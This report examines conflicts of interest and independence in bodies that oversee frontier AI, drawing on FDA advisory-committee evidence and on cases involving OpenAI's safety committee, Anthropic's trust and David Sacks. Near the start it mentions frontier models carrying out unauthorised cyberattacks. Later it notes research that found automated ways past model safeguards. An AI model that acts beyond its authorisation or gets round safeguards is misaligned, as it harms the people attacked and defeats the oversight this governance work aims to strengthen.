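# Independence and conflicts of interest in the bodies that oversee AI development

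## The bodies that oversee AI development and what independence is for

The most capable general-purpose AI models are called frontier AI, and a handful of companies build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have been closing the gap. The models now work through long problems with little human help, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Companies, governments and the United Nations have set up expert bodies to judge whether frontier AI is being developed safely. The members of these bodies depend on other people or organisations for their seats, pay or information, and those people or organisations often have a stake in what the bodies conclude.

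Independence matters in AI oversight because hardly anyone can check an overseer's findings for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details about a model's safety are rightly confidential, and that interpreting them takes expertise. The public therefore has to rely on someone else's assessment, and needs a reason to trust it. In medicine, which faced the same problem earlier, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* says that conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep professional judgement sound and to sustain public confidence in it. A body can judge soundly and still fail to earn that confidence. If a company's paid reviewer correctly finds a model safe, outsiders still cannot tell whether the payment influenced the finding.

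### Four kinds of body

Lab safety boards are part of the company's structure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), for example, can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, so it can replace the people who decide on a release but does not make that decision itself. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board has more direct power because it can halt a release.

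METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, is one of the best-known third-party auditors. An auditor can report that a model or a company's safeguards fall short, but the company still decides what to do about it. Most audits are voluntary, though Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

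Public agencies and testing institutes vary most in strength. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to hand over. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, has legal powers. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the office to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine.

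International scientific panels only advise. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for governments and has no authority over any particular model.

Non-binding advice can still influence a company. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the social media company's decisions about what users may post. Its rulings on whether a given post stays up bind Meta, but it can only recommend changes of policy, which Meta is free to reject. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, about 75 percent of which Meta adopted in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board, and the 75 percent is the Board's own count.

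### Whether any state licenses frontier AI

A licensing agency would be stronger than any of these, because a developer could not build or release a system without its permission. As of early December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or China required developers to seek permission because of a model's capabilities, though the American and Chinese governments had come close in different ways.

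In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made both unavailable to the public. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events and concludes that the scheme is voluntary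 in name only. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the president, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

Lawyers writing for Just Security argued in June that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would block any attempt. They may be right about a formal licence, but their argument applies less to a request that a company agrees to because it has just seen what happened to a competitor. Such requests let the administration block releases without the usual features of a licence, such as published criteria and a route of appeal.

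Congress could pass a statute, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. In December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

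Under the European system, providers of models that pose systemic risk must notify the European Commission about them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's guidance. Providers do not need approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can restrict or recall it afterwards.

China's regime looks most like licensing. Generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file or register with the authorities. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed a national filing by the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 72 for March and April 2026. Regulators may take down a public service that has not filed, according to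 Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The duty depends on a service's possible influence on the public, so it may cover a weak chatbot with a large audience but does not cover a very capable model that a company keeps for its own use.

A newer Chinese proposal does depend on capability. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes draft controls on exporting core technology for models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, or that have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on data the state considers important. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters already have to register such transfers while the draft is pending. These rules govern exports and do not determine whether a company may build a model or release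 it in China.

### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, described it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to sway professional judgement about a primary one more than it should. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as the patient's health for a doctor or the public's interest in safe development for a member of an AI oversight body. A secondary interest is anything else the person stands to gain or lose.

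Money is the obvious source of conflicts of interest, but a National Academies committee that built on Thompson's work also included professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues. Most of these are respectable things to want. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and compare, and the committee did not think it was necessarily more corrupting than the other interests.

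Under this definition, a person or organization can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. Suppose an auditor earns half its income from one developer and passes that developer's new model, and the model really is safe. The auditor did nothing wrong, but it had a conflict of interest throughout. People in this position often take offence at the term and ask to be judged by their record or by the quality of the decision. The committee answered that outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and that a serious attempt would intrude on the person's privacy. It added that most people affected by a decision cannot judge its quality, and the few who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This second point is especially important in AI, because the real test of whether a model is safe to release comes once people are using it.

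The National Academies distinguish conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties collide and neither is secondary. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that, as Yoshino and Lemos note, obliges it to balance its mission against profit. A director of such a company has a duty to consider profit, which may also tempt the director personally. Selling their shares removes the personal stake but not the duty.

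Rodwin argues in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the vocabulary of primary and secondary interests was unnecessary because "conflict of interest" already had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy. The choice of definition matters in practice, since nearly every expert has a conflict under a definition broad enough to include ambition and friendship. But the newer definition lets people discuss risk without accusing anyone.

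### Independence, impartiality, capture and accountability

Discussions of oversight often run these four ideas together, although a body can have any one of them without the rest.

Independence is freedom from control by those with a stake in the decision. A charter or statute may protect it on paper (formal independence) without ensuring that the body's decisions are free from such control in fact (independence in practice). An independent body can still be biased and unaccountable. For example, a panel might have its own endowment and members appointed for life, all of whom built their careers on the claim that fears about AI are overblown. No one could pressure the members or make them explain their decisions, and a critic of the industry would not get a fair hearing.

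Impartiality means deciding without favouring any party, including oneself. A company's own safety tester may be fully impartial, running the tests honestly and reporting that the model is dangerous, but her manager can still suppress the report or dismiss her.

Capture is the gradual shift of an oversight body towards the interests of those it oversees. It can happen without bribes, and to people who own no shares in the companies. For example, if an agency's staff learn everything they know about models from the developers' briefings, after some years they may come to see the developers' view of acceptable risk as obviously right. This can happen even if the staff are scrupulous, the law strongly protects the agency, and they testify to the legislature every year.

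Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. The EU's AI Office is quite accountable because it is part of the European Commission, which answers to the European Parliament and the courts. It is much less independent, since it works under commissioners who are also responsible for building up a European AI industry.

Yoshino and Lemos count the power to make binding decisions as part of independence, alongside secure funding and control over the body's own membership. It seems better to treat power separately, because a scientific panel can be entirely independent without having any, and a government can have a great deal without explaining how it uses it. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes Washington for such unexplained power. It argues that no named agency judges whether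 companies keep their commitments, no threshold defines a failure, and the executive can impose heavy sanctions without publishing its reasons. Cato is a libertarian institute that distrusts regulators on principle, but the unpublished August framework supports its criticism on this point.

### Why the problem is hard in AI

A food inspector can buy a product in a shop and test it in a laboratory, but someone who wants to know how a frontier model behaves before release, or how a company uses it internally, has to ask the company. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rest on public information and public products, which seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether anyone softened a bad result. When developers give outsiders more access, they do so through individual contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The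 paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complained to the Senate's leaders that under voluntary transparency, companies disclose only what they choose to (ARI, 2026). This gap in oversight may be widening. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they behave as they do.

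Jobs can also create conflicts of interest. The people best able to interpret a safety evaluation have often worked for a developer, or could, at a salary no public agency can match. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the auditing paper, spent years at OpenAI before he moved to Purser's institute, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that test models. They have first-hand knowledge of the subject, and some would gain from a larger market for audits. Brundage and his colleagues themselves want financial ties to be disclosed by law or rule, and they want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. Strict rules of this kind could leave a new body with very few people to hire.

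The same advantage extends to writing the rules. In October 2026 Anthropic was privately offering members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI safety, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. These provisions may be sensible, but they are a regulated company's proposals for limiting its own regulator, and few people in Congress have the technical knowledge to judge where those limits should be.

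Anyone who designs a body to oversee AI development, or decides how far to trust one, faces five questions. What interests do its members have? Who appoints them, and who can remove them? Who funds it? What can it do when it finds a danger? Who does it answer to when it gets something wrong?

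## Finding members' conflicts of interest and judging how serious they are

To judge its members' interests, an oversight body first needs a record of them. This is usually a register of interests, which lists what each member stands to gain or lose from the body's decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long kept such records on the outside experts who advise it on whether to approve drugs. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) describes the form these experts had to fill in before each meeting. It covered investments, employment, patents, research contracts and grants, along with consulting and paid speaking in the previous twelve months. The experts also had to include interests they were still negotiating.

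A body that oversees AI needs a somewhat longer list:

| Interest | What to record |
|---|---|
| Equity | Shares, options and fund holdings in AI developers, their suppliers and their competitors, with the value as a share of the member's wealth |
| Salary and consultancies | Who pays, how much, for what work, and how much of the member's income comes from that one source |
| Grants | The funder, the amount, the renewal date, and any stake the funder has in an AI company |
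| Past employers | Dates, any shares or deferred pay the member still has, and any agreement that limits what the member may say |
| Likely future employers | Offers, applications and talks under way |
| Family | The same entries for a spouse, partner or dependent child |
| Home institution | Gifts, contracts, research money, computing credits and special access to models |

A conflict of interest that arises through a member's home institution is easy to overlook because the money never reaches the member. A university laboratory may be unable to study frontier models without free access from a developer, which gives its director good reason to stay on friendly terms with that company. Drug regulation has a similar gap. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has policed its scientific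 members more closely than the patient and consumer representatives who serve with them, some of whom are active in groups that drug companies fund.

Members tend to report what the form requires and little more. In January 2002 the FDA began requiring details of each interest at meetings about a particular drug, including its type, its rough value, and whether it involved the sponsor (the company seeking approval) or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that members supplied these details at least 94 percent of the time afterwards. But the new rule did not require the competitor's name, and the share of cases in which members named the competitor fell from 54 percent to 1 percent. A register of interests for AI oversight bodies should require the name of every company.

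Someone also needs to check what members disclose. Lurie and colleagues had to work from statements read aloud at meetings because the FDA refused to release the disclosure forms. Twenty years later, the agency still looks for conflicts by reviewing a form that members complete, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. GAO calls for more openness about how the FDA decides what counts as a conflict. An AI oversight body could at least compare each form with company filings, grant databases and the member's published biographies.

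### Rating each interest

A complete register will contain many entries that hardly matter. In its 2009 report, the Institute of Medicine committee that built on Thompson's definition proposed a way to sort them. It judged each conflict by how likely the interest is to influence the member unduly and how serious the resulting harm would be.

The likelihood of bias depends on the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the member has. Value is best measured against the member's own finances. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone whose investment in an affected company exceeded $100,000 or 15 percent of their net worth. A net-worth test would catch a former employee of an AI start-up whose savings are almost all in its shares. A member who checks whether a model passed a fixed test has less discretion, and so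 less room for bias, than one who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The harm is more serious when the primary interest is more important, the decision affects more people, and no one can review and correct it. A biased vote on a research agenda does limited damage, but a biased vote to release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could kill a great many people. Confidentiality might then prevent outsiders from finding out why the members voted as they did.

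Some cases are easy under these criteria. An advisory panel member who owns $5,000 of shares in a large cloud company has a minor conflict, while a lab safety board member who earns a third of her income from the developer she oversees has a serious one. The hard cases combine a weak interest with a high-stakes decision, such as a board member whose research grant from the developer ended four years ago. The criteria do not produce a score, so the body still has to decide how much risk of influence it will accept. It seems reasonable to accept less as the possible harm grows, so a tie that would be tolerable on a scientific panel may not be on a board that approves releases.

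A body should also rate how serious a member's conflict is without considering how much it needs that member. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes how the FDA granted waivers after weighing the size of a member's interest against the agency's need for their services. Scarce expertise may justify accepting a conflict, but it does not make the conflict smaller. A body that combines the two judgements will tend to rate its most sought-after experts as the least conflicted.

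### Whether interests sway votes

The drug committees provide the best evidence, because their members declare their interests and then vote yes or no on the record. At a notorious 2005 meeting on three painkillers, 93 percent of the votes cast by people who had taken consulting fees from the manufacturers favoured the drugs, against 56 percent of votes by members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

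Researchers have since looked for the same pattern across many meetings. Lurie, then at the consumer group Public Citizen, and his colleagues collected the transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. Members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict in 28 percent of their appearances. The researchers could analyse yes-or-no votes on particular drugs from 76 of the meetings.

Meetings with more conflicted members were no more likely to favour the drug. Within the same meeting, however, members with a tie to a competitor were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug than members without one (relative risk 1.20, 95 percent confidence interval 1.12 to 1.28). Members with any tie were 10 percent more likely to do so. For ties to the sponsor, the relative risk was 0.74, which would mean that these members were less likely to vote for the drug, but this is very weak evidence because the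 estimate came from only 11 meetings and its interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39. Removing every conflicted voter would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed the outcome of any meeting.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analyzed a much larger set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, the odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the sponsor, and almost five times as high for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable difference from members with no ties.

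The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) translates her results into probabilities. Members overall had a 52 percent chance of voting for the sponsor. Those with an exclusive tie had a 63 percent chance, and those with an exclusive advisory board seat had an 84 percent chance. These figures fit her odds ratios. For an exclusive tie, multiplying the overall odds of about 1.08 to 1 (52 percent) by her odds ratio of 1.49 gives 1.61 to 1, or about 62 percent.

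The two studies therefore differ on which ties matter. Lurie and colleagues found an effect for ties to competitors, where one would least expect it, while Pham-Kanter found one for exclusive ties to the sponsor. Pham-Kanter's study is the better guide to sponsor ties because its sample is far larger, and Lurie and colleagues described their own sponsor analysis as greatly underpowered. Lurie and colleagues also had no separate category for people with exclusive ties, the group that Pham-Kanter found voted differently.

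Their result for competitors is harder to explain. One possibility they suggested is that a tie to any drug company may simply be a sign that someone already thinks well of the industry. Pham-Kanter raised a similar possibility about her own results when she told Relias Media that experts with many ties may depend less on any one company, or may simply be more expert or more sceptical. Neither study establishes whether ties change members' views or whether people with certain views are more likely to have ties. This may not matter much to someone judging a committee's verdict, since the committee leans the same way in either case, but it matters a good deal for choosing a remedy, because selling her shares would not change the attitudes a member already had.

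Later work has not settled the question. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that, on the FDA's narrow measure of a conflict, conflicts had a weak positive link with votes for approval, but on a broader measure the link was negative. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with a financial tie had three to six times the odds of praising the drug. On balance, members with a close and exclusive tie probably vote more favourably, but a simple count of ties is of little use in predicting votes.

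This finding only partly applies to AI. The drug committees voted on one company's product, so a tie to a competitor could counteract a member's tie to that company. An AI body often decides matters that affect every developer at once, such as how strict a licensing rule should be. A consultant who works for four AI companies doesn't depend on any one of them, but all four may want the weaker rule. Pham-Kanter also warned that experts might collect extra ties to look balanced.

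### What a modest bias does to a committee

Suppose eleven committee members vote independently, each with a 52 percent chance of approving a model. The chance that a majority of at least six approves is about 55 percent. If three of the members had an exclusive tie to the developer, and this raised their chance of approving to 63 percent, the chance of a majority would also be about 63 percent. The committee would then approve about eight more models in every hundred. If the three instead sat on the developer's advisory board and voted for approval 84 percent of the time, the chance of a majority would be about 78 percent.

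The calculation uses 52 percent as its starting point, but that average already includes members with ties, so the true starting point is slightly lower. More importantly, it does not account for members listening to one another and looking at the same evidence. Of the 76 votes that Lurie and colleagues analysed, 34 were unanimous, and three slightly biased members would not have changed those results. The bias matters when the committee is closely divided, which is also when outsiders have the most reason to want its judgement.

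### Bias that members cannot see

Many experts accept that money influences people in general but are sure it does not influence them. The Incidental Economist describes a survey in which only 5 percent of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect their own decisions, while a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists.

Don Moore, Max Bazerman and their colleagues tested whether people can put an interest aside when they try. Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore described the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. In one experiment, students estimated the value of a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. Everyone read the same information. The researchers then offered to reward them for private estimates that came close to those of impartial experts, so nobody gained by favouring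 a client. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30 percent higher on average than the buyers' auditors did, which suggests that the auditors believed their own biased figures.

In another experiment, 139 professional auditors judged a set of ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for another firm that did business with that company. Those who imagined being hired by the company under audit were about 30 percent more likely to find that its accounts complied with the rules.

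Both experiments relied on role-play, and the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous material. Practising auditors may be more careful than the participants because they can be sued for a bad audit, or less careful because they have real fees and long relationships to protect. Safety evaluations of AI models resemble the experiments in that the results are often ambiguous and the evaluator has to decide what they mean. If people cannot detect their own bias even when someone rewards them for accuracy, then a member's assurance that a tie makes no difference is weak evidence, and someone else should rate how serious the tie is.

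### Convictions and reputations

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A reader who finds such fears far-fetched might object that he had made up his mind before reviewing any models.

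Medical ethicists have disagreed about whether beliefs of this kind are conflicts of interest. Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues hold that ideological biases influence research and practice, and that people should disclose and manage them as they do financial conflicts. The argument is strongest when a researcher's reputation depends on a belief. Someone who has spent ten years predicting that AI models will cause disaster, or mocking that prediction, will look foolish if proved wrong, and so has something to lose by changing sides.

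Rodwin countered that many such interests are inherent to life and that nobody can eliminate them. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* adds that there is substantial evidence of bias from financial conflicts, and that lumping financial conflicts together with interests in general makes them harder to manage. In AI, a company could also use a broad definition of conflict of interest to keep its best-informed critics off a board while its own consultants declare their fees and stay on.

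A conviction by itself should not count as a conflict. It is an opinion about the question the body exists to answer, and if it is correct it improves the member's judgement. A reputation staked on that opinion is different, because recognition is a secondary interest under the definition used here. A fair test is what the member would lose by voting against his or her stated view. Someone who has only published a forecast would suffer some embarrassment, but the head of a charity that raises money by warning about AI might also lose a salary, which belongs in the register with the other financial interests.

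Strong opinions can still distort a committee's work, and the National Academies' earlier *Ensuring Committee Integrity* dealt with them separately, as "intellectual bias". An AI oversight body could do something similar by recording members' public positions next to the register and asking each member, before a review begins, what evidence would change their mind. It could then compare members' votes with those positions and answers.

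### A worked example: the chair of OpenAI's safety committee

Zico Kolter chairs the SSC, which had four members when Fortune (2025) reported on it. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and heads its machine learning department. When he joined OpenAI's board in 2024, the company said he was chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up, and had earlier been chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai. Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, also lists him as a co-founder of Gray Swan.

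Kolter's connection to Gray Swan, an AI security firm he helped to found, needs the most attention because companies that build AI models are natural customers for such a firm. If OpenAI were a customer, Kolter would be overseeing a company whose spending affected Gray Swan's fortunes. If OpenAI's competitors were customers, he would have a different conflict. The published biographies list his positions but not his shareholdings, his pay or Gray Swan's clients, so a reader cannot tell which of these conflicts he has, if either.

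Under the Institute of Medicine's criteria, his relationship with Gray Swan is close and current, and the value of his interest is unknown. He has wide discretion, because the committee has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and a bad decision could do very great harm. The tie therefore deserves a high provisional rating, which should fall sharply if he has no significant stake or the firm has no business with OpenAI or its rivals. The Bosch tie is less concerning unless Bosch has large dealings with OpenAI. The C3.ai job matters mainly if he kept shares, and the university post matters if AI developers fund his department.

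None of this is evidence that Kolter has made a bad decision, and OpenAI disclosed the Gray Swan role itself. The research that makes him well qualified to chair a safety committee also led to his conflict. In 2023 his team found automated ways to get past the safeguards of large language models, which is the kind of knowledge an AI security firm sells. He and OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing the size of any stake he has in Gray Swan, what the firm and Bosch pay him, and whether either company does business with OpenAI or its competitors.

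## Choosing between exclusion, divestment, recusal and disclosure

An oversight body that finds a serious conflict of interest has four remedies. From strongest to weakest, it can keep the person off the body (exclusion), require the person to give up the interest (divestment), keep the person out of particular decisions (recusal), or tell people about the conflict and let the person take part (disclosure).

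The choice depends mostly on whether the member can give up the interest and how many of the body's decisions it affects. A member can sell shares but can't divest a conflict that comes from a spouse's job. If a member of a scientific panel has a tie to one small start-up, the panel may discuss that company only once a year, so recusal disrupts its work very little. A tie to the developer that a lab safety board oversees affects everything the board does, so a member with that tie would have to recuse herself from every decision. She should not be on the board unless she can give up the tie.

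### Exclusion

Exclusion ends the conflict because the person no longer takes part in any decision. It also has the largest drawback of the four remedies, since the body loses the person's expertise even on matters the conflict never affected.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lost two of its five original trustees this way, according to Anthropic's notice about the trust. Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, stepped down in December 2023 to pre-empt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing centre, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

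Christiano's exit was hard to avoid. He was about to lead safety work at a government institute that would test frontier models, including Anthropic's. Few American companies build such models, so recusing himself from all work on Anthropic would have kept him out of much of the institute's safety work.

Matheny's conflict was only potential, and Anthropic did not name a decision that worried him. His exit probably benefited RAND most, because its advice on AI would be easier to dismiss if its president helped to govern an AI company. His exit also weakened the trust, which within five months had lost its leading specialists in AI safety and national security. The three remaining trustees all led non-profit organisations outside those fields.

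### Divestment

Divestment lets the body keep the expert and removes the prospect of financial gain. It does not remove friendships with former colleagues, hopes of a future job, or the opinions that led the expert to invest.

The member bears most of the cost of divestment. Shares in a private start-up may be hard to sell, and a sale can bring a large tax bill. American law lets most executive branch officials defer capital gains tax when they sell assets to comply with ethics rules, but not temporary advisers, who often have the most to sell. Some experts will turn down a seat because of the cost, and those with the most valuable shares may also have the most recent experience of building AI.

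Dan Hendrycks chose divestment. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that would have required developers to hire outside auditors. He had also co-founded the security firm Gray Swan with Zico Kolter, and critics argued that such a firm could profit from the bill. In July 2024 Hendrycks announced on X that he would give up his equity in Gray Swan and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

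This ended his direct financial interest, but he kept a working relationship with a firm that might still gain from the law. He also divested late, after the state senate had passed the bill in May. Divestment cannot undo any influence an interest had before the sale. An oversight body should therefore require members to divest before they start work, and should record the size of the stake, the date of the transfer and who received it. A sale to a relative, or one with a promise to buy the shares back, would leave the conflict in place.

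Matheny and Christiano gave up their oversight roles and kept their other work, while Hendrycks gave up his outside interest and kept campaigning. Hendrycks's choice is usually better for an oversight body that needs scarce experts, provided the conflict is mainly financial. It would not have helped Matheny or Christiano, whose conflicts came from holding two jobs.

### Recusal and waivers in American law

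Recusal stops a member from voting on some matters but lets them keep the conflicting interest. The body loses little of the member's contribution if those matters are few. But a member who leaves the room for a vote may already have helped choose the tests or set the agenda, and the remaining members know what their colleague would have wanted.

American federal law makes recusal compulsory for many conflicts. Under Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, an executive branch official commits a crime by taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that the official knows will directly and predictably affect his or her financial interests. The law also counts the interests of the official's spouse, minor child or business partner, of an organisation the official serves as a director or employee, and of a prospective employer with whom the official is negotiating. A "particular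 matter" may be a contract with one company or a rule aimed at one industry, but not broad policy that affects the whole economy.

An official can comply by staying out of the matter, selling the asset or asking for a waiver. Whoever appointed the official may grant a waiver after full disclosure, by deciding in writing and in advance that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Members of federal advisory committees can instead get a waiver under the test the FDA used, which weighs the conflict against the government's need for the member's services.

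David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. This temporary status, for people who work no more than 130 days a year, has looser ethics rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) points out that private companies may pay such employees for the time they spend working for the government. Sacks remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

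David Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Fortune (2025). The White House then gave him two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. The crypto waiver, as quoted by The Lever, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", so he could work on rules for the whole industry while he still had investments in it.

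White House lawyers reasoned that his remaining interests were too small to influence him. They put his private holdings in digital asset companies at under 3.8 percent of his investments. Measuring an interest against a person's wealth makes sense for most people, but it can permit very large holdings for a rich official. Someone with $1 billion invested could hold $38 million in an industry under a 3.8 percent limit. A body that limits its members' holdings should set a dollar limit as well as a percentage.

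Sacks's AI holdings drew most of the criticism. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* summarises an investigation in which the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments, 449 in companies with ties to AI. The newspaper found that his public filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates he sold the others. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis and amounted to a promise not to prosecute him.

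Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him money. He also said that the federal Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts in his firm's investments. In a letter described in The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025), his lawyers said he had taken every step the office found necessary. They denied that he had advanced the interests of particular companies.

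Sacks may well have lost money by selling and still have stood to gain from what he kept. Outsiders cannot tell how much without knowing what those stakes were worth. His appeal to the ethics office is also weaker than it sounds, because the White House wrote in the crypto waiver that it had consulted the office but made the decision itself, and the president had fired the office's director a month earlier. The case shows how a waiver can turn a strict recusal rule into something close to disclosure, which here was incomplete, though it does not prove that Sacks's advice was biased.

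In March 2026 Sacks said his time as a special government employee had ended and he would co-chair the president's science and technology council, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. The council is a federal advisory committee, so the test that weighs a member's conflict against the government's need could apply to him there. An AI oversight body can avoid the main weakness in his case by having someone other than the appointing official grant waivers and by publishing the value of every interest a waiver covers.

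### Paul Christiano's two roles

When Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he is still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government work in the past tense. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself in his government role from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

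Some recusal was probably unavoidable. Section 208 treats an organisation's financial interests as those of any federal employee who sits on its board, and the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI's commercial arm. The promise to stay out of all evaluations sensibly goes further than a bar on OpenAI matters alone, because OpenAI could benefit if CAISI found a serious flaw in a competitor's model.

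The recusal stops him from doing much of the work that made him valuable to the government. The foundation describes his work at CAISI as evaluating frontier models, including abilities that matter for national security, and developing ways to reduce the risks. He can no longer do the evaluations. He could still advise on safeguards, research and general standards, but it is unclear what counts as "OpenAI-related". A standard for testing frontier models would apply to OpenAI as well as other developers. He has little left to do at CAISI on frontier AI if the phrase covers such standards, and if it doesn't, he can help write rules for a company he helps govern.

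Even if he recuses himself and never reveals anything confidential, what he knows could also influence his advice at OpenAI. He may have learned about competitors' models through government tests, and he knows how CAISI looks for dangerous abilities. His CAISI colleagues may also find it awkward to deliver a harsh verdict on a company whose safety committee includes someone they work with.

The footnote covers only his government role. Suppose CAISI tests an OpenAI model and reports a danger, and the Safety and Security Committee has to decide whether to delay the release. Christiano would be judging the work of his own government colleagues. His experience might make him the committee member best able to understand the report, but he would have a reason to defend CAISI's methods. He could also learn something at OpenAI that he thinks the government should know but that he has a duty to OpenAI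 to keep confidential. Staying out of CAISI's evaluations would not resolve this conflict of obligation.

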